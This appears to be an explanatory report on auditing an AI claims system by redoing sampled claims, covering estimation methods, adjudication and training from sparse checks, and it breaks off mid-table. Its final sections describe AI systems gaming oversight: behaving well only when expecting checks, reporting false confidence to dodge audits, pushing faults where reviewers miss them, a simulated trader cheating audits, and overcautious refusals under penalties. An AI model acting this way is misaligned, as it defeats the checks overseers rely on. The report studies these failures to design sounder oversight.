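The AI was wrong on 26 of the 200 redone claims, or 13%. This overstates its error rate for the month because complex claims make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the month's work. To correct for this, each error is weighted by the number of claims it represents. A complex claim had a one in ten chance of selection, so each error among complex claims counts as 10, while each error among routine claims counts as 90. The weighted estimate is 500 errors, or 5% of the month's claims.

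With the same 300 hours of work, a simple random sample would have found about ten errors instead of 26. However, the stratified sample estimates the overall error rate no more precisely, with a margin of error of about ±3.1 percentage points against ±3.0 for the simple sample, because it uses only 100 claims to represent 9,000. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the insurer should redo about 43 complex claims and 157 routine ones, which would reduce the margin to ±2.7 points. The best allocation therefore depends on whether the insurer mainly wants to find errors or to estimate their overall rate.

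Risk-weighted sampling gives each output its own chance of selection, based on factors such as the amount at stake or a program's estimate of how likely an error is. To estimate the total number of errors, reviewers weight each sampled output by one divided by its chance of selection, so an output with a one in two chance counts as two and one with a one in 200 chance counts as 200. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, since finding a single error in an output with a one in 200 chance adds 200 errors to the total. Giving some outputs no chance of selection is worse, because weighting can't make up for errors that the sample could never contain.

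### Combining a few human results with many machine results

A second AI model could check all 10,000 claims cheaply, but it would make mistakes of its own. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use such a model without trusting it. People redo a random sample, and the comparison reveals how far the model's results are off on average. The researchers then subtract this difference, which they call the rectifier, from the model's results on everything else:

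estimated error rate = model's rate on the other claims − (model's rate on the redone claims − reproducers' rate on the same claims)

Suppose reproducers redo 200 claims and find ten errors, or 5%. The second model flags nine of those errors and three correct decisions, a total of 12 claims, or 6%, so it overstates the error rate by one point. If it flags 6.2% of the other 9,800 claims, subtracting that point gives a corrected estimate of 5.2%.

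The benefit is a smaller margin of error. From the reproducers' results alone, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = ±3.0 points

With the model's help, it becomes:

1.96 × √(variance of the model's mistakes / 200 + variance of its flags / 9,800) = ±2.0 points

The model made mistakes on only four of the 200 claims, so its mistakes vary less than the errors do. Without the model, the insurer would have needed about 450 reproductions, and 375 more hours of work, to get the same margin of error.

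A poor model can widen the margin. If it caught eight of the ten errors but also flagged eight correct decisions, the margin would be ±3.1 points, slightly wider than with no model. Later versions of the method solve this by multiplying the model's results by an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluation with automatic metrics, explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. With a suitable weight, the variance is no greater than with human results alone. In this example, the best weight is about 0.48, which reduces the margin to ±2.4 points.

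Researchers have since made the method easier to apply. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning sample sizes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a stratified version by Fisch and colleagues for evaluating language models.

Using a second model this way is safer than comparing its decisions with the first one's, because the reproducers will find some of the errors both models share and raise the estimate accordingly. The sample must be random, or the model's average mistake on the redone claims may differ from its average mistake on the rest.

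The method doesn't solve the problem of rare errors. Its usual margin of error relies on an approximation that works only when the sample contains a reasonable number of mistakes. If reproducers find 300 claims correct and the model flags none of the 10,000, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 300 clean reproductions are compatible with an error rate of up to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that avoid the approximation, but no formula can measure how often the model misses a type of error that never appears in the human sample.

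### The MASAI trial

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Very few women screened have cancer, so most second readings confirm that a normal image is normal. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which images needed a second reading.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how software randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups after the radiographer had taken the images, so the radiographer could not treat the groups differently. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist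 read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The second readings were not blind re-performance, because in both groups the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, radiologists also saw the risk score from the start. For higher-risk images, they could display the AI's marks on suspicious areas after a first look. The researchers showed the scores hoping to make radiologists more alert on high-risk images and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones.

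*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others were not yet visible.

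| | Second reading chosen by AI score | Two readings for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Only 7.2% of the women in the AI group had a score of 10, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in that group. They still found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

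The trial's main measure was the interval cancer rate, because it captures cancers that screening failed to find. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The trial therefore shows that, on this measure, selective second reading was not much worse than reading everything twice, but not whether it was better.

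The risk score worked well because it concentrated most of the detected cancers in a small group. Lång and colleagues gave the breakdown for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Few randomly chosen examinations would have contained a cancer for a second reader to find, but the radiologists detected cancer in one in 14 examinations with a score of 10.

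It is less clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right images for a second reading. The radiologists also had the AI's scores and marks, which may explain most of the extra cancers they found. Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's images, to compare how radiologists perform with and without it at each level of risk. An insurer can still learn from the trial that a good risk score saves a lot of checking. But at least one radiologist read every participant's images in MASAI, whereas no one would check most of the insurer's claims.

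### When the risk score misses a class of errors

The lowest-scoring group may have contained more cancers than the six that were found. Only one radiologist read each of those examinations, knowing that the score was low. A cancer that both the AI and that radiologist missed would appear only later, as an interval cancer, if at all.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran the AI on old Norwegian mammograms that two radiologists had already read independently. The version used in MASAI gave 87% of the cancers that the radiologists had found at screening a score of 10, but only 45% of the 200 interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%, so the score improved most on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

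Some of the interval cancers with low scores were probably invisible at the time, so a second reading would not have helped. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers from a related type of imaging, of which 19 had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists who reviewed those 19 knowing that cancer had followed still judged 12 as truly negative and found at least some visible sign in the other seven.

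The most direct way to find what a score misses is to have people check outputs regardless of their score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the same algorithm as in MASAI acted as a third reader. Of the 115 cancers the three readers found, the AI gave 13 a score below 10. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and three of the four had scores of 7 or less. The AI also found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, but the nine invasive ones were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. A simple count of cancers therefore makes the AI look better than a count weighted by how dangerous each cancer was would.

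These numbers are too small to prove a blind spot. In the German study, the AI found eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers and the average radiologist found about ten. In MASAI, Hernström and colleagues reported more triple-negative cancers in the AI group than in the control group, 16 against six. The AI group had fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 against 40, and the researchers considered whether these cancers tend to receive low scores. But the difference could easily be chance, and in the German study the AI found 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers while the average radiologist found seven. Such questions would be hard to settle in a programme where the score also determines how closely people look.

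The insurer could run into the same problem more quickly. Suppose it bases its risk scores on the AI's own confidence, and the AI tends to overlook letters that arrive late in a claim. The AI is confident about those claims because it missed the letters, so they get low risk scores. If reproducers redo only high-scoring claims, they will find errors there and the insurer will fix the causes. The error rate among redone claims will fall each month while the AI keeps missing late letters.

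The remedy is to give every claim some chance of selection, whatever its score. If 9,000 of the month's claims have low scores, the insurer could redo a random 300 of them for $36,000. If all 300 are correct, probably no more than about 90 of the low-scoring claims are wrong. The random checks should continue after every update to the risk score, because an update changes which cases are checked. In the Norwegian study, 24 of the 200 interval cancers scored 10 under the old version of the AI and lower under the new version.

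Random checks can easily miss rare errors. If late letters caused errors in only nine of the 9,000 low-scoring claims, a sample of 300 would have about a 26% chance of including at least one. Searching for claims with late letters and redoing those would work better, but an assessor would first have to suspect that late letters were causing errors.

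## Comparing the two results and settling disagreements

The insurer should set the rules for comparing results and settling disagreements before it sees any results. Anyone who sets them afterwards can make an AI system look accurate by treating inconvenient differences as trivial.

### What counts as the same result

The right criterion depends on what the task produces. In the table below, a rubric is a list of specific requirements that a result either meets or doesn't.

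| Criterion | Use with claims | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Both pay or both refuse | Bad reasons for a correct decision, and how serious a difference is |
| Numerical tolerance | Payouts within 5% of each other | Small errors that all go the same way |
| Rubric | Points that every assessment must cover | Faults that nobody thought to list |
| Third expert's judgement | A senior assessor compares two written assessments | The expert's own mistakes and preferences |

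Even when agreement requires an exact match, someone must choose which of the AI's answers to compare. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of earlier studies, describes 102,059 online medical visits in which an AI system gave clinicians a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The clinicians chose the top diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and one from anywhere on the list in 84.2%, so either figure could serve as the agreement rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the clinicians could see the list.

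*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter criterion for 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic. The AI and the physician counted as agreeing only if they matched on the type of diagnosis, the prescriptions (including the dose), the laboratory tests and the referrals. They agreed on 56.8% of visits. A difference over one laboratory test counted as much as a difference over whether to send the patient to an emergency department.

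When the results are numbers, how often they disagree depends largely on the tolerance. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, had at least five researchers independently reanalyse the data behind each of 100 published studies. They compared the results in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. 34% of the new results fell within 0.05 of the original and 57% fell within 0.20, while 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study.

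The insurer could set its tolerance at the smallest payout error it would bother to correct. It should also check the average difference between the two results, because if the AI pays 4% too little on every claim, each claim passes a 5% tolerance and the insurer still underpays all its customers.

Rubrics suit longer work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that each spend a simulated workday in an office job, with other AI models playing their colleagues. The 100 tasks have 566 checks, each naming one thing the agent must or must not do. For example, a television programming director must not offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager approves it. The researchers also had five AI models judge 446 of these workdays without the checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the workdays that had failed a check. They often described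 an act that a check forbids and approved of it.

The agreement rate also depends on the unit of comparison. Two human reviewers, working separately, agreed on 90.4% of the checks they both judged. But a workday passes only if it passes every check, and the reviewers agreed on 73.9% of whole workdays.

Two good reports or designs may look nothing alike, so an expert can compare the results without knowing who made which, as in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks. This is slow, and experts disagree with one another.

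### How many disagreements are the AI's fault

In a pay-or-refuse task, let *a* be the AI's error rate and *r* the reproducer's. If they err independently, the AI alone is wrong on a(1 − r) of claims and the reproducer alone on r(1 − a), so the earlier formula for the disagreement rate becomes:

disagreement rate = a(1 − r) + r(1 − a) = a + r − 2ar

Suppose the AI errs on 1% of claims and the reproducer on 5%. They then disagree on 5.9% of claims, or about 18 in a sample of 300. The AI is wrong in only about three of those. The table shows the expected numbers for three AI error rates, with the reproducer's rate held at 5%.

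| AI's error rate | Disagreements in 300 (rounded) | AI wrong | Reproducer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.1% | 15.3 | 0.3 | 15.0 |

The reproducer's mistakes produce about 15 disagreements per sample, however good the AI becomes. If the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the total falls only from about 18 to about 15. The count typically varies by about four between samples by chance, so the insurer would probably not notice a tenfold change in the AI's error rate in either direction. At 0.1%, three samples in four would contain no disagreements caused by an AI error.

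An insurer that treats every disagreement as an AI error would estimate the AI's error rate at 5.9% in the first case and 5.1% in the second. If it then changed the AI's decisions to match the reproducer's, it would introduce about 15 errors in each case while removing three in the first and less than one in the second.

When a task has more than two possible answers, two wrong results may also disagree. With error rates of 1% and 5%, this adds at most 0.15 disagreements in 300, so it hardly matters here.

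### Correcting for the reproducer's errors

If the insurer knows how often its reproducers are wrong, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the AI's error rate from the disagreement rate, *d*:

a = (d − r) / (1 − 2r)

With a disagreement rate of 5.9% and a reproducer error rate of 5%, this formula gives 0.009 / 0.9, or 1%. It is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests that miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and its uncertainty.

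The correction becomes unstable when the reproducer makes most of the errors, because it subtracts one number from another of nearly the same size. A sample with 22 disagreements gives an estimate of 2.6%, one with 18 gives 1.1%, and one with 14 gives −0.4%, which is impossible. If the AI's true error rate is 1%, about a fifth of samples would give a negative estimate. The 95% margin of error for 300 reproductions is:

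1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n) / (1 − 2r) = 1.96 × √(0.059 × 0.941 / 300) / 0.9 = ±3.0 points

The insurer would need about 1,500 reproductions to estimate an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point if its reproducers made no mistakes. If they erred on 5% of claims, it would need about 10,500, which is more claims than it handles in a month.

Even that assumes the insurer knows the 5% exactly. If the reproducers actually err on 6% of claims, the formula puts the AI's error rate at about 2.1% instead of the true 1%. If they err on 4%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Collecting more reproductions doesn't fix this, because the mistake is in the number the insurer subtracts. If the insurer had measured the 5% on 300 test claims with known answers, the margin would grow from ±3.0 to about ±4.0 points.

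In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data fit almost any rate from zero to nearly 10%. Much of the uncertainty arose because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

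A single error rate can also mislead when some cases are harder than others. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of software that detects faults in industrial machines, corrects human reviewers' labels separately for each group of recordings, using a range of error rates instead of one. The reviewers' false alarm rate was 58% in a blind test on the hardest recordings, while the researchers assumed 5% to 10% for recordings with clear sounds. An insurer that measures its reproducers on simple claims will underestimate their errors on complex ones and blame the AI for the difference.

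Shared errors distort the estimate in the other direction, because they look like agreement. If the errors were independent, the AI and the reproducer would both be wrong on five of a month's 10,000 claims. With the correlation of 0.11 from the fingerprint study, they would both be wrong on about 29, and the corrected estimate of the AI's error rate would be about 0.5%, half the true rate.

The correction is therefore most useful when the AI makes at least as many errors as the people who check it. If the AI makes fewer errors than they do, the insurer learns more by examining each disagreement individually.

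### Disagreements in which nobody is wrong

The formulas assume that every claim has one right answer. That is reasonable when deciding whether a policy had expired, but less so when valuing a flooded kitchen. Two competent assessors might arrive at $9,000 and $10,400, and both could defend their figures.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, measured how far competent people can diverge. They gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same data on football players and referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant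 effect and nine did not.

The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and the quality ratings other analysts gave their work didn't readily explain the differences. The teams had made different choices, such as which other characteristics of the players to take into account, and used 21 different combinations of these. Some of the differences may also have arisen because the teams were answering different questions. One analyst could compare all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned players while another compared only players in similar positions, and both could be right.

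Because a single, politically sensitive question about football might be an unusual case, Aczel and colleagues used 100 studies from across the social and behavioural sciences. In only 34 of them did every reanalyst reach the original conclusion. Across all 504 reanalyses, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite effect. People who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no more likely to match the original. The researchers accept that some of the differences may come from weak analyses, so the study doesn't show that every answer was equally good. But a reproducer who reached a different conclusion from one of these papers would have had poor grounds for calling the paper's conclusion an error.

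AI systems can now show cheaply where sound analyses of the same data reach different conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts testing the same hypothesis on the same data often reached opposite conclusions, even after an AI auditor had removed the runs with clear methodological failures. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents re-examined ten published papers. For every paper, they produced an alternative analysis that overturned the conclusion and that a separate validator rated as valid. An organisation could run a few such analyses before paying a person to redo the work. If the analyses disagree with each other, a single human result that differs from the AI's is only weak evidence that either is wrong.

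The insurer can reduce this kind of disagreement by writing a more precise question, such as by specifying whether assessors should value a kitchen at its replacement cost or its current worth. It should measure the remaining disagreement by having two people redo the same claims separately. If two assessors disagree with each other on 12% of claims, a 12% disagreement rate with the AI is not evidence that the AI is worse than they are. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* advises that one extra analyst is often enough to check whether a conclusion holds, but that measuring how much results vary takes many more.

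### When people do much worse than the AI

Barres and colleagues had people do the same simulated workdays as the AI agents. The 54 participants were American professionals in business and financial operations, with a bachelor's degree and five to ten years of experience. They had the same inbox, documents and simulated colleagues as the agents, and the same AI judge graded their work against each task's checks.

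In the first part of the study, 21 people each did eight tasks, four of them with an AI assistant. They met 39.6% of the checks working alone and 59.6% with the assistant. The assistant, which used OpenAI's Astra 6 model, could read and send messages for them and manage their calendar, but it couldn't open spreadsheets or documents.

The other 33 people each did three tasks from a set of 28, always with the assistant. The researchers chose tasks that needed no specialist knowledge and ranged from ones that AI agents usually failed to ones they usually passed.

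| On the same 28 tasks | Checks met | Workdays with every check met |
|---|---|---|
| People with the assistant | 58.7% | 19.8% |
| Best model alone (Astra 6.2) | 93.7% | 76.9% |

If these people had served as reproducers for Astra 6.2, and their errors were independent of the model's, their results would have differed from the model's on about 42% of checks, and the model would have been at fault in only about one in 11 of those cases. Their errors were less likely to be independent, though, because the assistant they used was an earlier version of Astra 6.2.

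With about three workdays per task, the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion about any one task. But it is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the overall gap, since the 95% interval for the people's score is 50.5% to 67.0%. People like these, working in these conditions, would be a poor choice for reproducing this work.

The result is much weaker evidence about specialists doing their own jobs. Participants arrived at an unfamiliar company, often in a role they had never held, and the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time. An agent's turn took 30 simulated seconds however much it read. Barres and colleagues therefore treat the human scores as a minimum. Participants explained 286 of the checks they missed, and said they would, or probably would, have met 204 of them in their own job. That count may be too high, because they also overestimated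 their scores in the study by 27 points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores.

The gap also depended on the kind of work. People passed 56% of the checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's secret, and the average AI agent passed 57%, though the best agent did better. People who do much worse than an AI system on most of a task may therefore still be useful for checking certain parts of it.

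### Adjudication

The adjudicator should be a third person. They should receive the claim file and the two results in random order, without labels showing which result came from the AI, so that neither automation bias nor loyalty to a colleague affects the decision.

Reviewers may still be able to tell which result is the AI's after the labels are removed. Zeltzer and colleagues had experienced physicians rate the AI's advice and the treating physician's decisions on a four-point scale from optimal to potentially harmful. The AI's advice had a fixed format while the physicians' notes were partly free text, so the raters could tell them apart. The raters scored the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in the rest. K Health, which developed the AI, funded the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. Bias could account for some of the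 AI's lead, but we can't tell how much from the study. The insurer could avoid the difference in format by putting both results into one template with the decision, the amount and the supporting documents.

The adjudicator also needs more than two options. "Both acceptable" covers the kitchen with two defensible values, and "both wrong" covers claims where neither party used the current policy terms. The scores that Zeltzer and colleagues report imply that at least a quarter of the ratings on disagreements scored the AI and the physician equally. A form with options only for who was wrong would have recorded all of these ties as errors.

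A written reason lets others check the decision and see what to fix. Where the adjudicators considered at least one of the two results inadequate or harmful, their most common criticism of physicians was that they had skipped tests or prescribed treatment without enough evidence. The AI sent patients to an emergency department unnecessarily more often than physicians did. In another 6% of these cases, the physician did better because what the patient said during the visit differed from what they had told the AI. Fixing that problem requires giving the AI better information.

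Reproducers should be able to challenge a decision, and a good record makes challenges quick to settle. Participants in the CoworkerBench study disputed 79 failed checks, saying they had done what was required. The researchers compared each claim with a log of the person's actions. The judge had been right on 43 and partly right on 30, typically because the person had acted too late or told the wrong colleague. It was wrong on two, and the other four checks were unfair to someone who followed the instructions.

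Adjudicators should also receive some claims on which the AI and the reproducer agreed. This stops them from assuming that one result must be wrong, and is the only way they can find shared errors. Zeltzer and colleagues included 85 of their 262 agreements, chosen at random, and weighted them to represent the rest. The raters judged both the AI and the physician inadequate or potentially harmful in about 5% of all visits. Reviewing only disagreements would have missed any of these visits in which the two made the same bad decision. But a small sample of agreements gives only weak reassurance. If the insurer's adjudicator rechecks 50 agreed claims and finds no errors, up to about 6% of all agreed claims could still be wrong.

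Adjudication gives a much steadier estimate than the correction formula. If the adjudicator is always right, the insurer can directly count the AI's errors among the 18 disagreements, and the margin of error falls from ±3.0 points to roughly ±1.1. The count still omits errors that the AI and the human both made.

The same process can measure how often the reproducers err. The insurer could slip claims with known answers into their work, or give them an old claim again months later, as researchers did with the fingerprint examiners. It could also have two people redo the same claims. If they err independently and equally often, their error rate is slightly more than half the rate at which they disagree, so a 9.5% disagreement rate means each is wrong on 5% of claims. The insurer should repeat these measurements periodically, on claims as difficult as those in the real sample.

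Adjudicators also make mistakes, which matters most when the AI rarely does. Suppose the AI errs on 0.1% of claims and the adjudicator decides 5% of disagreements wrongly. On average, the adjudicator would blame the AI for 0.75 of the 15 disagreements that the reproducer caused, and correctly identify only 0.27 real AI errors. Nearly three-quarters of the errors that the insurer attributed to its AI would be the adjudicator's mistakes. Requiring two adjudicators to reach the same verdict separately would remove most of these mistakes if the adjudicators erred independently. But the claims that reach an adjudicator are often difficult and can mislead both. In the urgent care study, the first two raters' scores differed by more than one level on 114 of the 199 disagreements, but on only two of the 85 agreements.

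## Using sampled reproductions to train and deter an AI system

The insurer can use its 300 monthly reproductions to train its AI as well as to measure it. Redoing 3% of claims is meant to improve the decisions on the other 97%, but this works only if the AI behaves the same way on claims that nobody redoes.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the basic scheme in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. Each time the system needs guidance on a decision:

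1. The system flips a biased coin that rarely lands heads. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or once in 100,000 decisions.
2. On heads, it sends the case to a person, whose response may arrive long after the system has acted. On tails, it consults nobody.
3. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin had landed heads, and acts on that prediction.

The system learns how good its predictions are by comparing them with the people's actual responses. The loop is counterfactual because the system usually acts on its prediction of what a person would have said if asked.

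If the insurer sampled 0.001% of its 10,000 monthly claims, a person would redo about one claim every ten months. Christiano thinks such low rates could suit a system that already understands people well. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without seeing any boxes dropped. A weaker system needs more examples, so the insurer would do better to keep its 3% sampling rate.

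In Christiano's essays, the person gives feedback or labels a case. Re-performance is a version of this in which the person supplies the answer without seeing the AI's. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that if the AI's output can influence the label, the AI may learn to make predictions that come true because it made them. An assessor who sees "refuse" and leans towards agreeing would teach the AI that refusing was right. Dai therefore wants the system to store its output where it cannot affect the label, which amounts to blinding the assessor.

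### The argument from unpredictable selection

In a second essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that this scheme gives an unusually strong assurance that an AI that decides well on the claims selected for a person to redo will also decide well on the rest. If any claim may be selected, the AI cannot predict which, and the draw takes place after it decides, then it cannot tell which claims a person will redo. Training on a fixed set of old claims gives no such assurance, because the AI may have learned patterns that don't hold for new ones.

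Whether the AI can predict which claims will be checked depends mostly on the organisation. Drawing the sample after the decision keeps the claim file from revealing the selection, but risk-weighted sampling can still make it predictable. If the insurer checks fewer of the claims on which its AI reports high confidence, training could teach the AI to report high confidence when it is wrong. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits as well as audits triggered by warning signs, so that AI agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect to be checked.

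Even perfectly random sampling guarantees only that sampled and unsampled claims have the same expected error rate. A 3% sample will usually miss a disastrous mistake that occurs once in 10,000 claims. "Behaving well" also means behaving as the reproducers would, so if they all misread a flood clause, the AI will learn to misread it on every claim.

The argument also applies only to claims from the same period. If policy terms change in June, an AI trained on labels from May could learn the wrong answer. Continuous training lets the AI catch up, but Dai warns that it might behave very badly while it adjusts. An AI that tries to match the label and one that tries to manipulate its score would also act identically until manipulation became possible, so nobody could tell them apart using samples drawn before then.

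### Learning from a small share of cases

Human feedback on a small share of an AI system's behavior can be enough to train it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether sparse checks could correct a misleading reward. A small language model solved arithmetic problems, each shown with a classmate's suggested answer that was right only 30% of the time. An easily computed score gave half its weight to repeating the suggestion. Training on this score alone cut the model's accuracy from 82% to 32%. When a program also verified a random 5% of answers (about 1,280 of the 25,600 in each training run), accuracy reached 98%,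 the same as with full verification.

Simply replacing the cheap score with the true result on 5% of answers would leave the other 95% of the rewards misleading. Wang's method gives the few checks enough weight to correct for this:

training reward = g + (Y − g) / s if someone checks the answer, and g if nobody does

Here *g* is a model's prediction of the result, *Y* is the true result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and *s* is the sampling rate. Suppose the insurer's AI wrongly refuses a claim, and *g* is 0.9 because the refusal looks sound. With 5% sampling, the AI gets a reward of 0.9 if nobody redoes the claim and 0.9 − 0.9/0.05 = −17.1 if someone does. The average is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 17.1 = 0, which is the correct reward for a wrong decision. The program that checked the arithmetic made no mistakes, so if the insurer's reproducers do, the insurer would need to redo a larger share of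 claims than Wang's percentage.

Longer tasks are harder to learn from final results alone. In another of Wang's experiments, the right decision depended on several hidden facts. An earlier clue hinted at each fact, but Wang designed the tasks so that no single clue predicted the outcome. With four hidden facts, and with checking one fact priced at a tenth of verifying an outcome, learning from verified outcomes cost 87 times more than learning from checks on the individual facts. Ordinary claims are probably easier to learn from than these tasks. Still, reproducers who record when the leak began and which clause applies give the AI more to learn from than those who record only "refuse".

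### How large a penalty must be

The −17.1 in the earlier example is so large because it must make up for the 19 times in 20 that nobody checks. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* uses similar reasoning to deter forbidden actions that an overseer would rarely detect. It proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, and quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishment must become heavier as it becomes less certain.

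Suppose the insurer's AI also earns training reward for speed, so it gains by skipping long letters. The insurer redoes 3% of claims, and reproducers detect 80% of these faults in the claims they redo. The chance of detection is 0.03 × 0.80 = 2.4%. For the fault not to pay on average:

penalty > gain / chance of detection = gain / 0.024, or about 42 times the gain

The reproducers' skill matters as much as the sampling rate. If the AI's faults become so subtle that reproducers detect only 8% of them, the minimum penalty rises to about 417 times the gain, and if reproducers detect none, no penalty is large enough to deter the AI.

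False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the advantage of behaving well. If reproducers wrongly fault 5% of the correct decisions they redo, the minimum penalty rises from about 42 to 44 times the gain. The greater danger is that when real faults are rare, most penalties will fall on correct decisions and train the AI to copy the reproducers' mistakes. The insurer should therefore adjudicate disagreements before applying penalties.

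Penalties can also reduce checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system and an auditor who earns a reward for each fault caught but bears a cost for each check. When penalties deter most faults, the auditor catches too few to justify the cost of checking, so it checks less and faults become worthwhile again. At the point where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, a heavier penalty reduces checking but not the share of faulty work, which depends on the auditor's rewards and costs. The insurer can avoid this by fixing its 3% rate in advance, so that managers can't cut it whenever the checks find nothing.

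Saunders points out two side effects, one of which is excessive caution. For example, an AI that must not plagiarise may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a coding model alongside an AI auditor and adjusted the rewards during training. The model submitted wrong programs on 57% of test problems, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed reward, but it declined to answer so often that it also solved fewer problems.

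The other side effect is that training may favour faults that are harder to detect. The insurer's calculation assumes that reproducers will keep detecting 80% of faults. But if they find faults more easily in short files than in long ones, penalties will push the AI's remaining faults into the long files, and the detection rate will fall. Sanchirico, in *Detection Avoidance*, criticises theories of law enforcement for the same omission, because they largely ignore what offenders do to avoid getting caught.

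A penalty above the minimum doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes simulations in which a language model acted as a trader and was randomly audited 30% of the time. If every audit exposed cheating, a penalty of more than about 3.3 times the gain would make cheating unprofitable. With a penalty of four times the gain, the trader still failed 17% of its audits.

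### Why rare penalties make learning noisy

A fine can deter a person who has only read about it, but a penalty for a trained AI system is usually a negative number in the training signal, which makes the behaviour that preceded it less likely. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call an AI system "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour more likely. If the insurer's supplier never retrains the model, a recorded penalty has no effect on it.

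Saunders assumes that the system can correctly model the penalty. In the discussion below Saunders's post, a commenter objects that very rare penalties might never appear in training at all. Even if they do, the system needs roughly this many examples of an action to learn its average reward:

examples needed = variance of the reward / (acceptable error)²

The table below applies this formula to the insurer, assuming reproducers detect 80% of the faults in the claims they redo. To make the fault clearly unprofitable, the insurer sets the penalty at twice the minimum, so on average the AI loses as much as it would have gained. The AI must estimate this average loss to within half the gain.

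| Share of claims redone | Minimum penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Examples of the fault needed |
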